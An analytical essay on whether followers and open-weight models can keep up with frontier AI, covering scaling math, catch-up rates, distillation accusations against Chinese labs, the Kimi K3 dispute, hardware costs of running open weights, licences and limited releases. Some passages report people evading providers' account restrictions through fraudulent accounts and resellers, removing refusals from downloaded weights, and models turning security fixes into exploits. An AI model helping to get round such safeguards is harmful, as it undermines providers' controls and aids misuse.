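Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns act much like a ceiling. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Lower is better. With the best use of C operations in training, the loss is

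L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

where L₀ = 1.7 is the part no amount of training can remove, A = 1070 and α = 0.155. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7.

The paper compares a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on training every year, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies that spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year (g_h) and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold (g_alg). The table is calculated from the paper's equations, and its last column shows how much ordinary text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error.

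| Years | Leader's training budget | Gap in loss | Tokens needed to tell the models apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 22 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 13 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 30 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 79 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing. The timing of the peak is uncertain, and with an older estimate of α (0.057) it comes after about a decade.

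Most people run models instead of training them, so the paper also considers a user who can pay a fixed amount per token. Leaving out the constants that convert dollars into parameters and parameters into operations, its equations are:

P(t) = C_inf × (g_h × g_inf)^t

user's loss = max(L₀ + A × [P(t)² × g_alg^t]^(−α), leader's loss)

leader's loss = L₀ + A × [C₀ × (g_alg × g_h × g_i)^t]^(−α)

gap = user's loss − leader's loss

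P(t) is the effective size of the model the user can afford after t years, and C_inf is the user's budget per token. The factor g_inf is the yearly gain from cheaper ways of running models, such as distillation and speculative decoding. C₀ is the leader's initial training compute, and g_i = 3.57 is the yearly growth in its spending. The max is there because the user can't do better than the best model in existence. (The paper prints the final subtraction the other way round, which would give a gap of zero whenever the user is behind.)

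The size is squared because developers usually train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text, which takes 100 times the compute. Squaring amplifies the effect of falling prices. The paper assumes that g_h × g_inf is 9, the slowest price decline in Epoch AI's 2025 study. The effective training compute behind the model a user can afford then grows 227-fold each year, compared with 14-fold for the leader's newest model.

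If the best model is 100 times too large for the user's budget at the start, the user catches up with the frontier after about 3.3 years. If prices fall fivefold a year, it takes 5.7 years. If they fall less than about 2.2-fold a year, the user never catches up. The benchmark studies found faster declines than that, but Zhu's average across the market was slower, at 1.7-fold.

The equations hold the budget per token fixed, so they don't account for how many more tokens reasoning models write. Gundlach and colleagues respond that extra inference probably works like extra training compute and has the same diminishing returns.

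### Whether a small gap in loss means a small gap in usefulness

The argument matters only if two models with nearly the same loss are about equally useful. *Meek Models* supports this with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. As loss falls, scores rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, so the leader's advantage on the exam grows and later disappears. The advantage lasts longer on tasks that require five correct answers in a row.

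However, the fitted curve levels off at 80% because no model in the data scored higher. This caps both models at 0.8⁵, or 33%, on the five-answer task, which is partly why they converge.

Without such a ceiling, small differences can matter a great deal on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task without error 37% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time. If both models keep improving, both will eventually finish that task reliably, but by then users may want tasks with 1,000 steps.

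The ideal-observer test is also less reassuring than it sounds. After ten years, 30 tokens, or only about 23 words, would still be enough for the observer to tell the models apart, though a human reader would need more.

Average loss can also hide the lack of a rare skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a specialised skill, and a model without it has a loss 2 points higher on those tokens. Its average loss is only 0.0002 higher, but it is useless to someone who needs the skill. The paper acknowledges that small differences may matter in competitive settings, and that its model may not hold for AI trained by reinforcement learning or on its own data.

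Its evidence from real models is mixed. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, but scores on that test have a ceiling too. In a comparison by model size, a rough proxy for training budget, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

The argument is most convincing for a fixed task that many models will eventually do well, and much weaker for work at the edge of what AI can do. Open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity than on broad tests, as one would expect if rare and competitive skills spread more slowly.

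### How fast the compute needed to catch up falls

A follower can match a leader's model with less compute than the leader used. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed in the main stage of training to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. More recent data, which also reflect improvements in later stages of training, suggest a much faster fall.

The recent estimate combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index from March 2023 to September 2025. For each of several scores, a trend line is fitted through the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a given score falls about 60-fold a year on average when scores with better data get more weight, but the median fall is only 16-fold.

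| Models included | Weighted average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Those with fairly reliable compute figures | 57-fold | 16-fold |
| The same, without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 | 44-fold | 16-fold |
| Only those with the most reliable figures | 47-fold | 13-fold |
| All models | 55-fold | 70-fold |

Estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score. The highest estimate starts with Grok 3 in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later, apparently with far less compute. Algorithms can't have improved that much in a week, and the gap was so large because xAI had used an enormous amount of compute. For another score, removing a single model could change the estimate from almost no fall to a ten-million-fold fall a year.

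A comparison of two Alibaba models is easier to interpret. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for the same performance falls at least 40-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a similar method and found a median of about tenfold a year, with results from 2- to 400-fold.

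Newer models may also be more heavily tuned to the tests, and reasoning models save on training by using more compute to answer. The 60-fold estimate came with a forecast of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2- to 200-fold. A critic who thought the method unreliable still predicted a 13-fold fall on the same index over the following year, so the disagreement was more about how much the trend lines prove than about the likely rate.

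The lag depends heavily on the rate. If a follower has a tenth of a leader's compute and its budget doesn't grow, it can match the leader's current model after 25 months at threefold a year, 10 months at 16-fold and 7 months at 57-fold. The last two figures are much closer to the lags researchers measure. A follower working alone would take longer than these figures suggest, because the estimates leave out failed experiments and the cost of any stronger model that supplied training data.

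### Whether leaders have a secret advantage

If leaders stayed ahead mainly through secret methods, followers would need to discover or copy those methods. If they stayed ahead mainly through compute, followers would need chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted

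logit(score) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

to scores on MMLU-Pro. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than others with the same compute. Dividing an effect by β and raising 10 to that power converts it into a multiple of compute.

Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start of the period, to GPT-4.5, the top model at the end. Shared progress contributed only a factor of 7.5 over the same period.

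Methods mattered much more at lower levels of performance. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally. Efficiency also varied within companies, and one of a developer's most efficient models could use compute 41 times as efficiently as one of its least efficient.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute. The evidence that leading developers have no large secret advantage is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They estimate that OpenAI used compute about ten times as efficiently as small developers, but the 95% interval runs from about one-fifth as efficiently to more than 500 times as efficiently. The figures for Anthropic and xAI are similarly uncertain, partly because these companies don't publish their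 training compute and the study had to rely on outside guesses.

Choosing GPT-4.5 also makes compute look more important, because the model was unusually inefficient for OpenAI. The study leaves out reasoning models. When the researchers added ten, including o1, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor.

### Publications, staff and chips

Followers learn some methods by reading about them. Lambert (2026), who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that Chinese laboratories build on one another's published innovations, which lets good ideas spread quickly among them.

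American laboratories publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. Lambert says that people in Silicon Valley also discuss technical secrets with friends after work. Nobody has measured how much job changes or these conversations shorten the lag.

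A follower can also learn just from seeing that something works. Once OpenAI showed that long reasoning greatly improved results, other laboratories knew it was worth pursuing, even though OpenAI hid the raw reasoning.

Cheaper chips alone help much less. If computing per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would need almost seven years to afford the same training run. Followers catch up in months because they also get better algorithms and, according to the leaders, take training data from the leaders' models.

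### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can distill its own model or a rival's, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* reports that Google also described attempts to copy Gemini but named no group.

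The accusations then spread to more companies. In June, Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). According to the US radio station WDEZ, Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted attacks from seven Chinese laboratories, the largest of them linked to Alibaba.

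Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest claim in a joint advisory (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies say the companies hid their identity by using resellers and grey-market services called transfer stations, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them.

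Some details of the advisory are hard to believe. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which can't be right because V3 and R1 both came out more than six months before GPT-5. The agencies may have confused them with the updated versions DeepSeek released later.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot has replied in the most detail, because Kimi K3 drew so much attention in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 and had built an internal platform for distilling American models. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have set a world record, since the two models were released only 15 days apart, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

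Xia's dates were wrong. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, so Moonshot had 37 days. That is probably too little time to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, but it could be enough to add Fable's answers in the last stage of training. Moonshot also had access to older Claude models much earlier.

Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited the company's own designs (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Huang said a new training method got as much out of 20 trillion tokens of data as training normally gets out of 40 trillion, which halved the cost of training. Moonshot also says changes to the model's structure made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. These are a company's claims about its own product, but they describe specific techniques, and Moonshot had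 published a report on one of them in March.

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, attacked K3 for weakening the financial case for frontier research but agreed with Moonshot that distillation could not explain the model's performance, 李 writes. Other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the distillation claims, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

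OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation on September 30, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. It linked part of a campaign against its reasoning models to people associated with Moonshot but gave no hard evidence, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

### How much distillation explains

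A rough calculation shows why distillation is attractive. At Claude Fable 5's posted price of $50 per million output tokens, 100 billion tokens of answers would cost $5 million. Those answers would equal only 0.5% of the text in a 20-trillion-token training set, but they could have a disproportionately large effect because developers could use them where good examples are scarce, such as in teaching a model to work as a software engineer.

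Distillation probably isn't the main reason followers keep up. Lambert thinks it matters less now that models learn more from their own attempts at tasks than from copying a teacher model. A follower still needs suitable tasks, a way to check the results and enough chips to run millions of attempts.

The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and many of their opponents also have money at stake. Caixin Global reports that in July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face defending distillation as an essential technique and opposing sweeping restrictions. Nvidia profits when more companies train models, and Meta openly used distillation for its open-weight Muse Glimmer.

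The US agencies recommend that providers share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. If providers blocked most distillation and the lag then grew by several months, that would be much better evidence that distillation matters than counts of accounts or exchanges.

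### What could widen the gap

The clearest constraint on Chinese developers is computing power, because US export controls limit which chips they can buy. Within 48 hours of launching Kimi K3, Moonshot said demand had far exceeded its forecast and was close to the capacity of its computing clusters. It stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. A company this short of chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model.

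If the leader's compute grew faster than a follower's, the follower would gradually fall further behind. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute, the compute needed to match a given model falls 16-fold a year, and the follower's own supply triples every year. The follower is then about seven months behind. If the leader's supply instead grows fivefold a year, the lag rises to about nine months after one year and ten months after two.

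Lack of money could slow followers more suddenly. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would have trouble raising funds, perhaps before the end of the year. Anyone can download their models and compete with them for customers, which makes training costs harder to recover. Moonshot requires an agreement from large resellers of K3, which is one way to keep more of the revenue.

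Closed developers also have private data on how people use their models. When a programmer rejects an agent's change or asks it to try again, the developer learns which attempts failed on real work. Interconnects describes this feedback as the first clear technical area in which closed developers could widen their lead, since they can train on it directly. The developer of an open-weight model gets little of this data when customers run the model on their own machines.

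AI could also speed up the leaders' research. Pilz and colleagues note that a company with better models and more chips could run more and better automated researchers, which would make its next models even more efficient. In *Meek Models*, algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year for everyone. If a leader used AI to double that pace on a logarithmic scale, to 7.8-fold a year, and kept the extra progress secret, its lead over a rival with equally fast-growing compute would grow by almost five months every year.

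But followers can use AI for research too. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code for internal software development. The leader gains an advantage only from models it hasn't released, or from running more copies than its rivals can afford.

### How Lambert's predictions have fared

In February 2026, Lambert thought it by far most likely that open models would stay six to nine months behind. They did better than that on broad public tests, where Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a leading model after 64 days. In cybersecurity, they were six to seven months behind in October.

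By mid-2026, Lambert was surprised that the leaders' much larger computing budgets hadn't produced a growing lead, but he still expected closed American labs to pull clearly ahead. Interconnects predicted that open models would keep pace on established benchmarks while closed models remained more reliable on unfamiliar work. Results since then fit that prediction quite well. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell much further behind when Artificial Analysis moved to harder tests with more private questions. Kimi's top score on command-line work also fits Lambert's view in February that open models would stay closest in coding.

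He also expected more alarm about powerful open models. According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. He predicted that the United States would begin to regain ground in the use of open models in early 2027. It is too soon to judge that prediction, although Amazon's Ergo gives American users a stronger option than they had in mid-2026.

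The funding prediction will also take time to test. Lambert expected money problems to affect new models only three to nine months after they began, so trouble that started in late 2026 would show up during 2027. One way to test the prediction is to see how long open models take to match Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. If none matches its score by May 9, 2027, the lag will be at least six months, roughly twice the recent average on broad tests.

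## Who can run an open-weight model

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a user can buy access from a commercial host, install the model on an organisation's own servers, run it on a personal computer, or split it across volunteers' machines on the internet. Only the first two are practical for the largest models. The table gives an example of each option, using different models because few people have tried the same one in all four ways.

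| Way to run the model | Example | Speed for one user | Cost | Who handles the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial host | Kimi K3 through Moonshot | Varies with load | $3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output tokens | The host |
| Own servers | Kimi K3 on eight Nvidia B300 chips | 101 tokens a second | About $17.50 an hour | The organisation |
| Personal computers | Kimi K2.5 on two Mac Studios | 24 tokens a second | About $19,000 to buy | The owner |
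| Volunteers' machines | Llama 2 70B on the Petals network | Up to 6 tokens a second | Free | Strangers, in encoded form |

### How much memory Kimi K3 needs

Moonshot's *Kimi K3*, the launch page for the model, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, stored mostly as 4-bit numbers. There are eight bits in a byte, so the weights should take up about

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes

or 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 18 of them.

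The actual download is larger. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips, measured it at 1.56 terabytes. One reason is that the 4-bit numbers come in groups of 32 that share a scaling factor, which raises the average to 4.25 bits. Another is that Moonshot keeps the attention layers and several other parts at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis. The layer sizes on Moonshot's model card imply that the experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters. If another 57 billion or so take 16 bits each, the total matches the download:

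(2.72 trillion × 4.25 + 57 billion × 16) ÷ 8 ≈ 1.56 trillion bytes

That would fill 20 H100s and leave almost no room for users' conversations. Hyperstack also split every layer evenly across all the chips, so the number of chips had to divide both the model's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168. The largest number that divides both is 32, and the next largest, 16, is too few chips to hold the model. Hyperstack therefore used 32 H100s in four servers, at $64 an hour.

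Even then, the model barely fit. Hyperstack advertises the model's full context of a million tokens, but its startup log recorded space for only 140,352 tokens, shared by all users, so it could not have handled even one prompt of the advertised length.

Newer chips have more memory, but vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says Kimi K3 barely fits on one server with eight B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the smaller B200s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more closely connected chips, because larger groups run the model more efficiently. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, so it should need similar hardware.

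### Why unused experts still take up memory

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 92 expert layers has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token. Across all the layers, the experts used for a token hold about 49 billion parameters. Another 57 billion parameters are used for every token, which brings the total to about 106 billion, close to Moonshot's figure of 104 billion. The chips therefore do about a twenty-seventh of the arithmetic that a conventional model of the same size would need.

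The memory requirement doesn't fall in the same way, because each layer selects its experts for each token only when that token arrives. All 896 experts therefore have to be ready.

An owner with too little memory could leave the experts on a disk and load them when needed, but each token would require reading about 26 gigabytes of expert weights. A fast disk that reads 10 gigabytes a second would take 2.6 seconds per token, or 43 minutes for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would help, though probably not enough for comfortable use.

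Mixture of experts also helps less in small models. In Gundlach and colleagues' data from November 2025, conventional open-weight models were the cheapest way to get low scores on GPQA Diamond, while mixture-of-experts models were better value at higher scores. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an expert has to be a certain size to be useful, and that choosing experts and moving data between them adds overhead. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer too, so their design may not explain the whole difference.

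### Commercial hosts and private servers

A commercial host is usually the cheapest option because it can keep a server busy with many customers at once. OpenZeka tested Kimi K3 on one server with eight B300 chips. A single user got 101 tokens a second. With 64 users, each got 27 tokens a second, but the server produced about 1,700 in total, 17 times as many as with one user.

The speeds and costs in SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* imply that a B300 costs about $2.19 an hour, or $17.50 for the server. At that rate, a million output tokens cost about $48 when one person uses the server and $2.80 when 64 share it. Moonshot's posted price is $15, so someone who wants their own server pays more than three times what Moonshot charges.

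A private server can save money for an organisation with many users. In Smékal's coding runs with Kimi K3, output made up about half the bill, so a million output tokens, with the accompanying input, would cost about $29 from Moonshot. A private server would be cheaper if its users together averaged more than about 165 output tokens a second, day and night. At K3.1 Pro's lower prices, they would need to average about 250.

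Those figures leave out staff. The server costs about $153,000 a year, less than the $250,000 assumed earlier for one software developer. A company that runs the model only during office hours would have to rent the server by the hour, which can cost much more than SemiAnalysis's figure, or pay for it while it sits idle.

The best settings for a private server also differ from those for a busy host. Speculative decoding raised the speed for OpenZeka's single user from 101 to 188 tokens a second, but with 64 users it cut each user's speed from 27 to 11. vLLM's developers got a bigger gain for one user, from 118 to 370 tokens a second, on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Programmers benefit most, because the large model accepted about 4.7 tokens per step when writing code but only 2.6 in creative writing.

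Many organisations run their own servers for reasons other than cost. A host can read what its customers send, but text on a company's own machines never has to leave the building. The company can also train the model further on its own data and keep the exact version it has tested. The hospital in the earlier example could keep using the same weights for years even if every host dropped them. Renting a server gives most of this control, but the data centre's owner still has physical access to the machine.

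Even customers who pay a host to run an open-weight model have more choice than they would with a closed model. An American company that wants Kimi K3 but doesn't want to send its data to China can buy access from an American host.

Open-weight models have also been good value. Gundlach and colleagues plotted scores on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, against the cost of running the test in November 2025. Open-weight models made up most of the best-value choices at low and middle costs, while closed models held most of the top scores. The comparison covered only one exam, and the low end has become more competitive since. In Artificial Analysis's October 2026 index update, Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap closed model, outscored every open-weight model.

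### What fits on a personal computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card trailed the best models overall by a year or less on several measures, including GPQA Diamond and user votes (*Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, 2025). A copy of the study on Longterm Wiki gives a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with 40 billion parameters stored at four bits each takes up 20 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the conversation.

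Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject up to late 2026, has no newer measurement for consumer hardware. If the pattern still holds, a model running on a single gaming card should match Claude Fable 5.2 between May and November 2027. That seems optimistic for long tasks, because even Kimi K3.1 Pro, 70 times the size of a 40-billion-parameter model, fell well behind the leaders on harder tests.

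Models that run on phones are further behind. The investor Tunguz claims that one of them, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, matched GPT-4o after 23 months. The comparison uses HumanEval, a basic programming test that many models do well on, so it shows little about whether Gemma matches GPT-4o on other tasks.

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) examined how many of the things people ask AI a local model could handle. They gave more than 20 open-weight models about a million questions, half of them from real ChatGPT conversations and most of the rest reasoning problems. Each question needed only one reply. The models used at most 20 billion parameters per token.

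The best local model of each year improved quickly:

| Year | Model | Share of questions handled |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | 71.3% |

The paper's headline figure is higher, at 88.7%, but it counts a question as handled if any of the local models got it right. To achieve that in practice, a user would need to install all the models and always know which one to ask. Lucky guesses can also raise the figure. In MMLU-Pro, one of the four question sets, each question has ten possible answers, so if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time.

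The 71.3% figure is a better guide, but it also has limits. GPT-OSS-120B has 120 billion total parameters, and the test machine was an Apple computer with an M4 Max chip, which can have up to 128 gigabytes of memory. The smaller Qwen3-8B, which fits on many ordinary laptops, handled 57.5%. For the chat questions, a local model passed if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model, so it didn't have to match GPT-5 or another leading closed model.

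Local models were much better at chat than at reasoning. The best one handled 88.9% of the chat questions but 64.9% of the problems in the main reasoning set. Someone who wants help with a letter may not need a frontier model, while an engineer is more likely to need one.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a system that sends easy questions to a local model and hard ones to a large model in a data centre. Perfect sorting cut the cost by 73.8% compared with sending every question to the large model, and sorting that was right 80% of the time cut it by 59%. Most of the saving came from using smaller models, so a commercial host could get much of that saving by running the same small models in its data centre.

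A data centre also uses less electricity per answer. Nvidia's B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as the M4 Max when each handled one question at a time. Handling 64 questions at once on data-centre chips raised efficiency another 11- to 20-fold. A person at a laptop usually has only one question at a time, so local use can't benefit much from handling questions together.

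People with more money can run larger models at home. Alpha Insights reports that in January 2026, Alex Cheema ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 at 24 tokens a second on two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Those machines cost about $9,500 each at launch. If they generated tokens nonstop for three years, the purchase price alone would be about $8.40 per million tokens. Epoch AI estimated about $0.14 per million tokens for a full rack serving the very similar Kimi K2.6.

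Kimi K3 would need four such machines, or about $38,000 at launch prices. It also uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2.5, so it would probably run more slowly. A buyer would need a strong reason, such as keeping confidential work offline, to choose these machines over paying a host.

### Splitting a model among volunteers' computers

Researchers from the BigScience project released Petals in 2022 for people who could not afford any of these machines. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, so Petals had each volunteer's computer store a few consecutive layers. The user's computer turned a token into a list of numbers and sent the list to the first volunteer's computer. That computer ran its layers and returned the result, which went to the next volunteer, and so on until the last layer produced the next token.

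Each volunteer's computer also kept the cache for its own layers. If one disconnected, the user's computer found another machine with the same layers and sent it the earlier data so it could rebuild the cache.

Petals ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, at about one token a second on consumer graphics cards. By 2023, it reached up to 6 tokens a second with Llama 2 70B and 4 with Falcon 180B. This was several times faster than loading a model piece by piece onto one graphics card, and fast enough for a patient user to chat with the model. At 6 tokens a second, a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers would take almost an hour, which is far too slow.

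The main obstacle is delay, because each token has to pass through every machine before work on the next one can begin. The time per token is roughly

computing time + number of machines × delay per machine

In a Petals test with 12 simulated servers, raising the network's round-trip delay from under 5 to 100 milliseconds cut the speed by more than half. More bandwidth wouldn't help much, because each message is small and most of the delay comes from distance and routing.

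Kimi K3 would be much harder to run on volunteers' computers. Its weights would fill 49 RTX 5090 cards. With a network delay of 50 milliseconds at each card, these delays alone would add about 2.5 seconds per token, or 41 minutes for a 1,000-token answer. If each volunteer had a 99% chance of staying connected for the next hour, the chance that all 49 would stay connected would be only 61%. The network would therefore need spare copies of every layer, which would take even more memory.

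Volunteer networks also lose much of the benefit of batching. With one user, each of the 49 cards is idle most of the time while it waits for the others. Serving many users makes use of that idle time, but it doesn't speed up anyone's answer, and each card has little memory left for the users' caches. Volunteers pay for the hardware and electricity, even if the service is free to users.

Privacy is weaker too. The volunteers receive lists of numbers instead of text, but someone who has the model can often work out some of the original words from these numbers. A dishonest or faulty machine can also return wrong results. Colleagues who trust one another could avoid both problems with a private network, though they would still face the delay.

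Later projects have improved on parts of the design. Parallax, a system from 2025, plans which machines should hold which layers and then picks a fast route for each request. Also in 2025, the company Prime Intellect used contributors' machines around the world to generate answers for training a model with 32 billion parameters. Each contributor ran the whole model, so no data had to cross the internet partway through computing a token. The company checked the results for tampering. This approach suits large jobs that can wait, but it works only for models that fit on one contributor's equipment.

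The fastest of these results came from machines in the same room. Cheema's two Mac Studios used software from Exo, the company he co-founded, and were connected by a short cable with very little delay. They ran K2.5 six times as fast as Falcon 180B had run, though K2.5 is more than five times as large. The cable explains only part of the gain, because the machines were also faster and K2.5 has a mixture-of-experts design. Both machines had the same owner, so the result doesn't help people who hoped to use a frontier model by sharing spare computers with strangers.

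### The price of memory

The shortage of memory chips in 2026 makes running a model at home harder to justify. AI data centres buy so much memory that manufacturers have less reason to make it for ordinary computers. Micron, one of the three main producers, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand so that it could supply larger customers.

Hosts also pay more when memory prices rise, but they can spread the cost across users. If memory rose by $5 a gigabyte, the 1.56 terabytes needed for Kimi K3's weights would cost an extra $7,800. Someone with a private machine would pay all of that, while a host serving 64 users at once would pay about $122 per user.

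Better small models counteract rising memory prices. If next year's 20-billion-parameter model does what today's 40-billion-parameter model does, running it will take half as much memory, which would cancel out a doubling of the memory price. The shortage therefore most harms people who want to run the largest models themselves, and matters less to those who are happy with last year's performance and already own a suitable computer.

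### Licences

Large hosts need Moonshot's agreement before they can sell access to Kimi K3. The licence, published on Hugging Face, also covers modified versions, so a host can't avoid this rule by training the model a little further. It exempts companies that only pass requests on to another host, and products that use the model only for specific features.

A second rule requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither rule applies to internal use, even by a very large company.

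Licence terms can become stricter from one model to the next. Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the 2025 licence for Kimi K2 had only the rule about displaying the name. Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own new licence. Companies that build on open-weight models can't assume the next version will come on the same terms, though they can keep using the one they have.

### Weights that nobody can recall

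The developer of a closed model can fix a dangerous fault for every user at once, or block users who misuse it. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do neither. It can take down the original files, but not the copies, and anyone with a copy can try to train the model to stop refusing requests.

Developers therefore have to take precautions before release. Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This should make the model less useful to criminals at first, but someone with the right data and enough chips could teach it some hacking skills again.

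In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If Z.ai now decided that the model was too dangerous, it could withhold the next version but could not recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

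The need for expensive hardware gives only limited protection. It stops most people from running the largest models at home, but at SemiAnalysis's chip costs, a server that can run Kimi K3 comes to about $420 a day. A criminal group could easily afford that, so any check on who uses the model would have to come from the companies that rent out the chips.

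## Who got the newest models first: the record of releases

In December 2024, anyone with enough money could get a new AI model at launch by buying OpenAI's most expensive subscription. Since April 2026, however, developers have several times refused to sell their best model to customers who could have afforded it. The high cost of inference therefore doesn't alone determine who gets a new model first.

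| Model and launch date | Launch price | Who could use it first | Stated reason for the limit | Wait for general release | Wait for a comparable open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 pro mode, December 5, 2024 | $200 a month | Anyone who paid | Extra computing | None | About 6 months, for ordinary o1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 7, 2026 | $25 / $125 | Just over 50 organisations | Hacking ability | 63 days, as Claude Fable 5 | 4–7 months |
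| Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | $10 / $50 | Anyone, for three days | US export controls | None, then a 19-day suspension | 2–5 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics model, papers posted October 6, 2026 | Not for sale | OpenAI | – | Not released | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 28, 2026 | $2 / $10 | Selected cyber defenders | Head start for defenders | 13 days | None by December 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 9, 2026 | $8 / $40 | Anyone | – | None | None by December 3 |
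| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 9, 2026 | $8 / $40 | Vetted organisations | Misuse in hacking and biology | Not planned | None by December 3 |

*Pairs of prices are for a million input tokens and a million output tokens.*

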